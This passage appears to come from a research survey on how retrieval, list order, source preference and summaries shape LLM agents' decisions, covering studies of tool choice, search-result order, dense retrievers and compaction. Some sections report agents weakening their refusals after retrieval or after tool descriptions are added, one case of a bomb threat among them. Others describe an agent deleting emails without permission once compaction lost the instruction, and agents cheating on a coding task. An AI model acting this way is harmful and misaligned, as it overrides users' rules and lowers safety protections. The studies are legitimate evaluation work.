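bias = ½ × (|p<sub>1</sub> − 0.2| + … + |p<sub>5</sub> − 0.2|)

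Here p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>5</sub> are the shares of choices that went to each tool or, for position bias, to each place in the list. If the first place gets 60% of the choices and the other four get 10% each, the bias is ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1), or 0.4, so 40% of the choices would have to move to make the split even.

All seven models in the main comparison were biased towards both certain positions in the list and particular tools, but the balance varied. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 0.50 for position bias and 0.25 for tool bias, while the largest Qwen3 model scored 0.17 and 0.33. Models tended to choose by position when no tool in the group stood out. The best predictor of which tool a model favoured was how closely the tool's description matched the wording of the request.

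Blankenstein and colleagues propose filtering the list down to the tools that can do the job, then picking one at random. This removes most of the model's bias. It also gives the filter much more influence, because every tool that passes has an equal chance of being picked and the rest have none. If five weather services pass and one is slow or unreliable, the system will still use it a fifth of the time.

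*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) also tests selection, using models from 2026. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools. For each MCP tool, a model sees the server's name, the tool's name, a description, and a list of the inputs the tool accepts. In records of 367,174 tools, Li and colleagues found 169 named "send_email", with 78 different sets of inputs among them.

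Five models chose from lists of two, three or five tools. The tools in each list differed in just one of those four things, and their order varied. Differences in the inputs changed the models' choices most. When one of two email tools had an address field named "recipient_id" instead of "to", the models picked that tool only 1 to 10% of the time. When the field was named "receiver", they picked it 35 to 51% of the time. This is probably because "recipient_id" suggests an ID number, while the request contained an email address. A field name that a developer may consider a technical detail can therefore determine whether an agent calls the tool.

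Position mattered most when the tools differed only in name. The models then often picked the first one listed, and in several comparisons position alone determined Qwen3.7-Plus's choices. But when a request included sending a copy to a second person and only one tool could send copies, all five models chose that tool even when it was listed second. Li and colleagues turned off or minimised the models' reasoning, which probably made the position effects larger.

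Both selection experiments start from a finished list, so they can't show how often a retriever leaves out the best tool.

### Rotating the list

Suppose an agent keeps choosing hotel A, which the website always lists first. The agent may be choosing it because the ranker puts it first, or it may favour hotel A wherever it appears. A researcher can find out which by moving the first item to the end of the list, running the agent again, and repeating this until every item has been in every position once, which takes three runs in total for a list of three hotels.

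| Order of the list | Choice of an agent that always takes the first | Choice of an agent that always takes A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | A | A |
| B, C, A | B | A |
| C, A, B | C | A |

In the original order, both agents pick hotel A. Over all three runs, the first agent picks each hotel once, always from first place, so its choices depend entirely on the ranker. The second picks hotel A from first, third and second place, so it prefers that hotel regardless of the order. Real agents fall somewhere in between. Counting choices both by position and by item separates the position effect from the agent's own preferences.

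Rotation balances the order of products, as Expedia's random shuffling does, but it guarantees an exact balance with few runs. Researchers still have to count choices by position as well as by product. Buecheler and colleagues warn that an agent that always takes the first of two products will choose each product half the time once the order is balanced, which looks like indifference between them.

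Rotation also leaves each item with mostly the same neighbours, so it could miss an effect such as a hotel looking cheap because it follows an expensive one. Blankenstein and colleagues checked their results against fully random orders and found little difference. A more basic limit is that rotation tests only the order of the list, while the retriever still determines which items are on it.

### A preference that belongs to the agent

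*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park et al., 2026) tested whether agents favour items from particular websites. The researchers gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, accommodation or academic papers. Each agent searched the web, received up to ten results, and selected those that suited the request. The researchers then repeated the selection with each list in every rotation.

A website could look favoured because of its items' positions or because its items are better. Song and colleagues therefore had a language model check which of the user's requirements each item met, without showing it the website's name. They compared two items only if both met the same requirements and were in the same position. For example, they checked whether the agent selected hotel A when hotel A was third, and whether it selected hotel B when hotel B was third. From many such comparisons, they estimated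 how strongly each model favoured or avoided each website.

Every model favoured some websites and avoided others in all three fields, and their preferences were largely the same. All 12 favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, another general retailer. Ten favoured Booking.com, and six avoided Expedia.

The researchers next tested whether a favoured website could make up for a worse item. They compared pairs of items that met the same requirements, except that one item met one more. They counted the cases in which the agent selected exactly one of the two.

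| Website of the worse item | Website of the better item | How often the worse item won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favoured | Avoided | 68% |
| Neither | Neither | 19% |
| Avoided | Favoured | 2% |

These are medians across models and fields. The 19% is roughly the ordinary error rate, and the website's name raises or lowers it substantially. The figures exclude cases where the agent selected both items or neither, so they don't mean that users get a worse item in 68% of such searches. The ranker cannot have caused the gap, because every item appeared in every position equally often.

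An agent might have good reasons to favour a website, such as a better returns policy or more reliable listings, even if its items meet fewer of the stated requirements. The check for requirements also used only the title and a short extract, so a favoured website's items might have had other advantages in the rest of their text.

Song and colleagues tested the second possibility in further experiments. When they hid the websites' names and addresses, the agents' preferences weakened. When they kept an item's text the same and changed only its label, every model in every field selected it more often under a favoured website's name than under an avoided one's. So the name itself has an effect. It is harder to say whether that effect is unjustified, but an agent that passes over a hotel with everything the user asked for is at least not following the request.

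Source preference may not fade as models improve. In both the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones.

Song and colleagues tested two explanations. In one experiment, they trained models on pairs of better and worse items. If the better item came more often from one website, the models learned to favour that website as a shortcut for judging items. Balancing the pairs so that each website supplied the better item equally often could reduce an existing preference.

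The other explanation is that agents use a website's reputation to fill gaps in what they know about an item. If a search result doesn't mention whether a hotel has parking, the agent may assume that it does when the result comes from one website and that it doesn't when it comes from another. Supplying the missing information reduced source preference, as did a prompt warning against such assumptions. A retriever that fetches fuller descriptions could therefore reduce this bias, while reordering the results would not.

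## Research agents and the documents they are given first

A research agent answers a question by searching a collection of documents, opening some of the results and writing up what it finds. Unlike an agent that picks a product or a tool from a list, it can open a second document or search again before answering. In experiments, agents still gave many more wrong answers when a misleading document came first. In a working system, the retriever determines which document comes first, and many retrievers rank certain kinds of text higher whether or not the text contains the answer. The documents a retriever returns can also affect whether a model refuses a harmful request.

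### Swapping two search results

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured how much the order of search results alone changes an agent's answer. They used 200 small fictional worlds. A program generated the people and events in each one, so no model could have learned the answers in training. In one world, the question is who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Of the 20 documents in that world, three name Ines Ashdown, the right answer, two name Maren Morrow, and the rest support neither.

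The agent has two tools, one that searches by keyword and one that opens a document in full. A search returns up to three documents, each shown as a title and a nine-word extract. The agent can make three tool calls before it has to answer, enough to search once and open two documents.

The first search always returned the same three documents: one supporting the right answer, one supporting the wrong answer, and one supporting neither. Each model attempted every question twice, with the first two of these documents swapping places between attempts. Opus 5, for example, gave the wrong name in 30.5% of worlds when the document supporting the wrong answer came first, and in 4.5% when the document supporting the right answer did.

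Xiao and Yu detected an effect in nine of the ten models, ranging from 7.6 to 66 points.

| Model | Rise in wrong answers with the misleading document first (points) | Trials in which the model made no choice | Wrong answers after opening the correcting document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 21% | 66% of 181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 8% | 69% of 193 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 53% | 22% of 159 |
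| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 41% | 41% of 198 |
| Opus 5 | 26.0 | 3% | 0% of 58 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 64% | 12% of 175 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 67% | 16% of 190 |
| Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 14% | 34% of 165 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 89% | 4% of 192 |

The last column covers only trials with the misleading document first. For the tenth model, Fable 5, so many responses were missing that even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

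The models also answered the questions without searching, with the full text of all five relevant documents in the prompt. In this setup, it made no detectable difference to nine of the ten models whether the first document supported the right answer or a wrong one. The exception was Qwen3-Next, with an effect of 7.5 points.

### Correcting documents left unopened

Opus 5 gave wrong answers only when it had not opened the correcting document. When the misleading document came first, it opened the correcting one in 58 of 200 trials and never gave the wrong name in those 58. In the other 142 trials, it gave the wrong name 61 times (43%). An audit found that eight of those 61 answers had mentioned the wrong name without choosing it, and excluding them would lower the figure to 37%. The order changed the answer by changing what the agent read, much as Expedia's ranking affected bookings by changing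 which hotel pages people opened.

MiniMax M2.5 opened the correcting document in 181 trials and still gave the wrong name in 66% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same problem. Both models opened the document containing the right fact and did not use it, so getting them to open more documents would not be enough.

The figures for Opus 5 don't prove that opening the correcting document prevents errors, because the agent chose which documents to open. It may have opened the correcting document mostly when it already doubted the first one. If so, some errors might remain even if it were made to open both every time.

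### Tied evidence and a small budget

Some of the wrong answers are not clearly mistakes in reasoning. An agent that uses its three calls to search once and open two documents has one document for each name. The documents are typically 17 or 18 words long, and in a separate check a model could barely tell the two kinds apart by their wording. When the evidence for each name is equal, an agent can guess or decline to choose. GLM-5 declined in 89% of trials, so the order of the documents had little chance to affect its answers, which probably explains why order had the smallest effect on this model.

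Giving the model all five documents breaks the tie, because three support the right name and two support the wrong one. It also removes the short extracts and the limit on how many documents the model can open. The comparison therefore can't show that searching by itself makes a model more sensitive to order. A model can also avoid the wrong name without giving the right one. Even with all five documents, GLM-5 made no choice about two thirds of the time.

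The effect also appeared in two earlier versions of the experiment, which handled the budget and the first page differently. In both, every model gave more wrong answers when the misleading document came first, but the size of the increase varied a lot. For Opus 5, it was 7 points in one version and 36 in the other.

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, gave agents much more opportunity to search. Their fictional worlds contain 15,476 articles averaging over 4,000 characters, and an agent can use tools for up to 100 rounds. Several independent articles support each true claim. In half of the runs, the researchers added one plausible but false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2% in those runs. The agents rarely searched further when sources disagreed, and they remained confident in their wrong answers.

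A tight budget and very short documents therefore can't be the whole explanation. But Shah and Ozgur added a false article, whereas Xiao and Yu only moved one, so the fall in accuracy combines the effects of the article's content and its position. GPT-5 showed almost no position effect when Hashemi and colleagues had it choose song titles, which is a reason to suspect that the content caused much of the fall. Putting the same false article in tenth place would help separate the two effects. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and current agents may check more sources.

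### A wrong guess in the search query

An agent's search terms also affect which documents it sees first. In another experiment by Xiao and Yu, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell by 43.5 points. The model put the suggested name in 79% of its queries, up from 14% without the suggestion, and the keyword search worked correctly by returning documents that contained the name. The results included evidence for the right answer in 20.5% of trials, down from 76%.

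Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 lost no measurable accuracy. Instructing GPT-5.6 Luna to look for evidence against its leading answer raised its accuracy by 30 points. The same instruction lowered MiniMax M2.5's accuracy by 10.5 points, even though the model opened opposing documents more often.

Earlier search results can also hold an agent back. Xiao and Yu started some agents with a record of ten unproductive search steps. Qwen3-Next then found a productive line of search in 23.5% of trials, compared with 87% after an equally long record of neutral searches. For seven of the other models, the drop was 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points.

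### What embedding-based retrievers favour

Xiao and Yu fixed the first page of results themselves, and their search tool matched keywords. Many working systems use an embedding-based retriever, also called a dense retriever, which tries to match meanings. It turns the question and each document into lists of numbers, q and d, and typically scores the document by multiplying the numbers in matching places and adding up the results:

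score = q<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + q<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + … + q<sub>n</sub>d<sub>n</sub>

A single list of numbers represents the whole document, so irrelevant text can dilute the part that matters. Some retrievers average over the text. In a simplified example, suppose the sentence with the answer would score 0.9 on its own and an unrelated sentence would score 0.1. A document with the answer and eight unrelated sentences scores (0.9 + 8 × 0.1) / 9, or about 0.19. A one-sentence document that mentions the right subject but doesn't answer the question might score 0.5 and rank higher.

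In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested for such preferences by changing one feature of a document at a time. Retrievers favoured short documents and those with the answer near the beginning. They also gave higher scores to documents that repeated the name in the question or used exactly the same form of it. For instance, a retriever might fail to match "Gomez" with "Gomes".

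The researchers then combined these biases in 250 pairs of documents. In the pair for the question "Who publishes the video game Assassin's Creed Unity?", the first document repeats the game's title and mentions only that it received mixed reviews. The second names Ubisoft as the publisher, but surrounds this fact with sentences about a town in Nigeria. The eight retrievers ranked the document with the answer higher in between 0.4% and 8% of pairs.

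This test is deliberately extreme. Facts in real documents are rarely surrounded by unrelated sentences, and many systems reduce the problem by splitting documents into short passages. Still, GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when given the document containing the answer, but did about as badly with the one the retrievers ranked higher as it did with no document.

Some retrievers also favour text written by a language model over human text with the same meaning. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, traced this preference to training. They mixed human-written passages with versions rewritten by the language model Llama 2, then searched the mixture with a retriever called Contriever. Before training on examples of relevant results, Contriever ranked the right human-written passage first for 23.5% of questions and the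 right machine-written one first for 19.6%. After training on MS MARCO, a widely used set of search queries and relevant passages, it ranked the human-written passage first for 25.9% and the machine-written one first for 32.5%.

Other retrievers without such training favoured human text on one dataset and machine text on another, so the preference is not inherent in the method. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) attributes it to training examples in which superficial features of the writing happen to predict relevance, so retrievers learn to use them as a shortcut. An older theory held that retrievers prefer predictable wording, which is common in machine-written text. Xion and Nejdl found little support for it, because their measure of predictability agreed with relevance only about as often as would be expected by chance. Keyword-based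 retrievers show no uniform preference, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

If both versions contain the same facts, this bias does the reader little harm, though human authors get fewer readers. It would do more harm if machine-written pages contained more errors, because the retriever would then pass those errors to agents that rarely look beyond the first results.

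Small changes to a retriever can greatly affect an agent's answers. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) kept the same agent and documents and changed only the settings of BM25, a standard keyword method, to suit long documents. Recall rose by 76.8% and accuracy by 71.0% in relative terms. By contrast, a better retriever hardly changed the Zanzibar medical assistant's answers.

The collection being searched also affects an agent's accuracy. When *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) expanded a collection from about 100,000 to 9.8 million documents, keyword retrieval improved but embedding-based retrieval got worse. The accuracy of one agent with an embedding-based retriever fell from 10.36% to 7.11%.

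### Refusals after a search

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but a model that refuses one as a chatbot may comply once it can search. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025; first titled *Safety Devolution in AI Agents*) compared five models without retrieval, with Wikipedia and with web access. GPT-4o mini refused 96% of a set of unsafe requests without retrieval and 85% with Wikipedia. Without retrieval, Llama 3.2 3B refused 80% of questions that invite stereotypes, such as whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries. With Wikipedia, it refused 50%, fewer than a version of the same model with its refusal mechanism removed.

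The answers also became more stereotyped. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the least biased, GPT-4o mini's average score fell from 4.28 to 3.54 with Wikipedia, and Gemma 3 4B's fell from 4.83 to 2.22. Some of this change may reflect accurate answers. For example, when asked whether men or women are more likely to be victims of domestic violence, the agent with Wikipedia answered that women are. Yu and colleagues call that answer statistically supported but say it could reinforce stereotypes.

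A single retrieved document was enough to lower refusals, and retrieving more documents or more accurate ones made little further difference. On 250 harmless requests, retrieval did not affect safety. Yu and colleagues concluded that the mere presence of retrieved text weakens a model's safeguards. But their agents also had tools and instructions to search and answer, so the text may not have been the only cause.

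Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, separated the effect of the text from that of the tools. They scored eight models' responses to harmful requests from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| What the model received | Average harmfulness |
| --- | --- |
| The request alone | 1.80 |
| An irrelevant page, fetched with a tool | 1.72 |
| A relevant page, pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
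| A relevant page, fetched with a tool | 2.66 |

Irrelevant pages did no harm, so merely having retrieved text can't be enough to cause harm. Relevant pages raised the score by 0.67 without a tool and by 0.86 with one, so the text accounted for most of the increase.

Even pages that argued against the harmful act raised the average score, to 2.25. In one case, a model that had refused to write a bomb threat produced one after reading an evacuation guide for fire wardens. The guide did not contain the harmful details, so they must have come from the model's training. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a page on a dangerous subject activates what the model learned about that subject in training. Masking the page's subject-specific words restored the refusal, which supports this explanation.

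In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) partly disagree. They asked five models 346 harmful questions with different sets of Wikipedia documents and measured how often each model gave the correct, and therefore dangerous, answer.

| Model | No documents | Documents with the answer | Related documents without the answer | Unrelated documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
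| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Documents that contained the answer made every model much more dangerous, while related documents without it made three of the five models less likely to give the answer. When software rated how harmful the responses were, only Qwen 2.5 7B's became clearly more harmful with related documents. With unrelated documents, the models often declined only because the documents lacked the information, so the low figures there don't show that the models had become more cautious.

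The choice of models may explain much of the disagreement. Four of the eight models that Nawal and colleagues tested belong to the Qwen 2.5 family. Pages that argued against the harmful act raised the score by an average of 0.7 for those four and 0.2 for the other four. Both studies therefore suggest that harmless pages on a dangerous subject are a serious problem for some models and a small one for others.

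Tool descriptions can weaken an agent's refusals before it retrieves anything. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot but only 3% once its prompt included an agent's role, instructions and tool descriptions. They traced most of the effect to the structured, code-like format of the tool descriptions. In three models, the internal signal that separates harmful from harmless requests weakened, and rewriting the descriptions as plain text recovered between half and four fifths of the loss. Having models judge each request with plain-text descriptions before using the tools raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6%.

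Most of these experiments used small models. When Yu and colleagues gave Gemma 3 models access to Wikipedia, refusal rates fell less in the larger models. On one set of harmful tasks, the rate fell from 82% to 24% for the smallest model and from 91% to 70% for the largest. Nawal and colleagues found that pages arguing against the harmful act raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), which tests models that process images as well as text, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to refuse 13.6% of harmful requests without tools and 18.1% with them. The effect is smaller in larger models, but safety tests without tools would still not detect it.

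Retrieval can also cause the opposite error. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes how models can refuse harmless questions when the retrieved documents contain harmful text.

A search tool can make a model's answers more reliable by declining to return results when its collection does not contain the answer. Search tools normally return their closest matches anyway, and the model may then make up an answer. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested a tool that instead declines and explains why. For Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 32B and Haiku 4.5, this cut invented answers to unanswerable questions by 84% without lowering accuracy on answerable ones. The tool still has to detect when the answer is missing, and a tool that catches more of these cases also declines more questions it could have answered. It had little effect on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus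 5.5, which answered from memory when the tool declined. For those two models, the paper recommends putting the instruction not to guess in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) instead of in the search results.

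## A financial analyst model that finds a fact and does not use it

Some of the research agents in the previous section opened the document containing the right answer and still gave a wrong one. A fact can reach a model without affecting its decision. *Reading Is Not Using*, a preliminary draft by Liu and Liu (2026), measures this gap in models that read company filings and recommend whether to buy, hold or sell the shares.

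### The influence of one paragraph

Liu and Liu wrote a paragraph for each of twelve American companies' annual reports, describing a specific risk with exact figures, such as how close the company was to breaching the terms of a loan. They also wrote five neutral paragraphs of the same length. The model read a shortened report containing one of the six paragraphs, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to "sell".

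The marginal decision influence of the risk paragraph is

influence = P(sell with the risk paragraph) − average P(sell with a neutral paragraph)

Suppose the model gives "sell" a 30% probability with the risk paragraph and an average of 27% across the five neutral ones. The risk paragraph's influence is then 3 percentage points. This is the counterfactual influence of a fact instead of a component, with neutral text as the reference. Liu and Liu averaged over five neutral paragraphs because any single one could shift the model's answer slightly.

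They then lengthened the input from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) by adding accounting and legal text unrelated to the company. The information about the company stayed the same, so a sensible reader had no reason to give the risk less weight. In separate runs, they asked the model what information the filing contained about the risk and checked its answer.

In a 2,000-token filing, the paragraph raised the main model's probability of recommending a sale by 3.2 points. Its influence fell to the noise level between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. Liu and Liu had measured that level by inserting ten irrelevant paragraphs per company and recording how much they moved the answer. At 128,000 tokens, the paragraph's influence was 0.4 points, but the model still retrieved the facts for all twelve companies. It never reported the risk when the filing didn't contain it.

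This model would have received full marks on a test made up only of questions about the filing. A retriever that supplied the paragraph would have had perfect recall but almost no influence on the recommendation.

However, the retrieval test was easier than the decision, because the test question specified what to look for and the request for a recommendation did not. The model could find the risk when told to look for it, but that doesn't prove it would notice the risk unprompted.

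In long filings, the model could still largely distinguish worse risks from milder ones, but the difference hardly affected its recommendation. Liu and Liu wrote seven versions of each paragraph, from almost harmless to near default. The worst version produced a sell probability 23 points higher than the mildest at 2,000 tokens, but only 4 points higher at 128,000 tokens. When they compared versions in pairs, the more severe one got the higher sell probability 93% of the time in short filings and 79% in long ones.

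The total amount of text seems to matter more than the distance between the fact and the question. Moving the paragraph from 1,000 to 5,500 tokens before the question made no difference in an 8,000-token input. Lengthening the input to 32,000 tokens while keeping the paragraph 1,000 tokens away lowered the paragraph's influence by 0.8 points. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in older models. Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 of 1,000 exam questions word for word from inputs padded to 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

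Liu and Liu also looked for the cause inside the model, which carries information forward by looking back at the text and by keeping a running summary of fixed size. When they replaced the summary with one from a neutral filing, the paragraph lost about two thirds of its influence, even though the model could still look back at the paragraph. Stopping the model from looking back removed nearly half of the influence. A summary of fixed size has less room for each fact as the text gets longer, which would explain the decline, but the experiments didn't test that directly.

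### Differences between models

The table gives the influence of the risk paragraph in percentage points, with the unrelated text placed before the company's report.

| Model | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 9B (the main model) | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 4.7 | 1.8 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
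| Qwen3.5 27B | 10.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

The largest of these models still responded to the risk at full length, about as strongly as the main model did at 2,000 tokens, but its response was two thirds weaker than it had been initially.

Qwen3.8-max, a commercial model, instead estimated the probability that the company would default within a year. The paragraph raised its estimate by 6.1 points at 2,000 tokens and 3.2 at 128,000. The 3.2-point effect is above zero but no larger than that of an irrelevant paragraph, and the drop from 6.1 could be due to chance. The evidence of a gap is therefore weaker for this model.

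The main model is a base version, which has not had the further training that turns a model into an assistant. The assistant version of Qwen3.5 9B behaved more strangely. In inputs of 8,000 tokens or more, the risk paragraph made it 3 to 5 points less likely to recommend selling when the unrelated text came first, and slightly more likely when that text came last. Liu and Liu have no explanation for this.

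### Twenty real filings

Researchers wrote the risk paragraphs in the main experiment, so Liu and Liu also tested twenty real annual reports. They removed a risk disclosure that the company had written, put neutral text in its place, and compared the model's recommendations with and without the disclosure.

For Qwen3.5 27B, the disclosure raised the sell probability by 3.7 points in an excerpt of about 2,000 tokens and by 0.0 points in the complete filing, even though the model retrieved the disclosure from all twenty complete filings. The 3.7-point effect could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 7.9 points. For the sixteen disclosures that were clearly bad news, the effect in the excerpts was 4.2 points and statistically significant. The 9B model did not respond to real disclosures even in the excerpts.

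Liu and Liu call this test on real filings exploratory. A complete filing contains much more information about the same company, some of which might justify giving one risk less weight, a problem the main experiment avoids. The result agrees with the main finding but couldn't establish it alone.

### Notes that leave the fact out

Developers often handle long documents by adding a summariser, which shortens the text before the main model sees it. Liu and Liu had the main model take notes on each part of the filing and then make its recommendation from the notes alone. With this method, the risk paragraph's influence was −0.1 points at both 2,000 and 128,000 tokens.

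The reason is in the notes, which left out the disclosure in all 24 cases at 2,000 tokens and in 21 of 24 at 128,000 tokens. The cases covered twelve companies, each tested with the unrelated text before the report and again with it after. The model had mostly copied revenue, expenses and cash from the start of each part until it ran out of room. When Liu and Liu inserted the risk paragraphs into twelve complete filings, the notes left out the facts every time.

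The summariser therefore filtered out this fact almost every time. It had a tight length limit and only a general instruction to take notes, so one with more room or better instructions might keep more.

### Restating the fact beside the decision

Liu and Liu found one method that restored the paragraph's influence. They asked the model what was in the filing about the specific risk, then placed its short answer next to the request for a recommendation. They kept the whole filing in the input.

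| What the model had when it decided | Influence at 2,000 tokens | Influence at 128,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The filing | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Its notes, without the filing | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| The filing and an exact copy of the paragraph | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| The filing and a restatement of the key facts | 12.6 | 8.5 |

With the restatement, the paragraph raised the probability of a sale for all twelve companies at full length. A restatement written by the researchers worked about as well as the model's own. Copying the paragraph word for word into the same place had little effect, so putting the facts near the decision was not enough. Liu and Liu also tested longer reasoning on Qwen3.8-max, and it did not restore the paragraph's influence.

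At 2,000 tokens, the restatement quadrupled the influence of a fact that the model was already using, although nothing about the company had changed. The experiment has no independent measure of how much the risk should matter, so it can't show whether the increase from 3.2 to 12.6 points improved the model's judgment.

The restatement also depended on a question from researchers who already knew which fact mattered. In a working system, a person or an upstream component has to choose the questions. If the questions cover a company's risks and never its strengths, the model will probably recommend selling too often.

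### Summaries and investment forecasts

A summary can also change a decision by keeping a fact and dropping the details that put it in context. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two models judge whether the outlook for a company's shares was good, neutral or bad, using either the full text of company documents or a short summary by another model. For sections of quarterly reports, switching to the summary changed the judgment in 31.5% of cases, while rereading the full text changed it in 7.0%.

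Caveats, comparisons and similar context made up 25% of the facts in the full text but only 9% of those in the summaries. When the researchers restored the missing context, the models returned to their original judgment in 37% of the cases where it had changed, compared with 16 to 19% when the researchers restored other facts. Telling the summariser to keep such context lowered the share of changed judgments from 31.5% to 21.2%.

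A changed judgment is not necessarily worse, because the model may have ignored important facts in the full text. Lee and colleagues therefore also compared forecasts with the shares' actual returns, using a commercial forecasting product. Forecasts based on plain summaries were less accurate than those based on the full documents. When an agent checked several summaries against the source and chose the best, the forecasts were 8.3% more accurate than those based on the full documents, measured by the correlation between predicted and actual returns.

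### Summaries of an agent's own instructions

Agents also need summarisers for their own history. When a long task nears the model's input limit, the scaffold replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) records that an agent deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, despite a rule she had set. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue says that her large inbox triggered compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction".

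In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the problem. They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to delete any until told. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number to 13, so the agent sometimes disobeyed even with the instruction in its input.

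Across the wider tests, summarisers kept an average of 17% of such instructions. A separate component that collected the instructions and attached them to the summary kept more than 90%.

Most of those summarisers were small models. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found smaller losses in 44 real coding sessions, where summaries kept 81% of users' requirements. The summaries dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

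Salle and colleagues also gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. The first summary dropped about one of the three on average, although the scaffold included an instruction to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7.

More frequent compaction did not measurably change the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, because the agents could still read their goal in the summary and their work in saved files. A test of task performance alone would therefore not detect the loss of the rules. But the agents that cheated had started cheating before the first compaction, so losing the rules can't have been what made them start.

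### News that arrives after a decision

A decision can also go wrong because something changes after the model makes it. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that picks a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40, the electricity company announces emergency work at a substation, which will leave the restaurant without power. The notice names only the substation, so a search for the restaurant's name won't find it.

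They tested several ways of delivering such notices to decisions already made. (They call this routing, but it chooses which decisions receive a notice, not which model answers a request.) In a test with 128 invented decisions, half should have changed and half should have stood. Accuracy is

A = (1 − π)K + π[ρS + (1 − ρ)L]

Here π is the share of decisions that should change, K is the share of the other decisions that the model rightly keeps, and ρ is the share of decisive notices delivered. S is how often the model makes a needed change after the decisive notice arrives, and L is how often it does so without it.

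| How the system chose notices | Decisive notices delivered | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | Ministral 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delivered none | 0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Matched the option's name | 25% | 62.5% | 57.0% | 52.3% |
| Matched the text of the decision | 62% | 78.9% | 60.2% | 55.5% |
| Also matched background facts | 100% | 93.0% | 61.7% | 54.7% |
| Also matched a list of events to watch for | 92% | 91.4% | 64.1% | 61.7% |
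| Delivered everything | 100% | 91.4% | 56.2% | 56.2% |

The last three columns show the accuracy of the final decisions. Adding background facts raised delivery from 62% to 100%. This improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy by 14.1 points and Qwen3-235B's by 1.5, while Ministral 8B's fell by 0.8. Someone who looked only at delivery would expect a large improvement for all three.

The weaker models did use the decisive notices, since every model changed its decision at least 90% of the time after one arrived. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 had changed exactly those decisions, matching the text of the decision would have been 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.62, or 81%, accurate, close to the actual 78.9%.

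Qwen3-235B and Ministral 8B lost accuracy by also changing decisions that should have stood. Both abandoned every decision where a related disruption would end before the activity began. Matching background facts delivered more decisive notices, but also 89 misleading ones, up from 17. The list of events, which Claude had written when the decision was made, delivered 20 misleading notices and gave both weaker models their best results.

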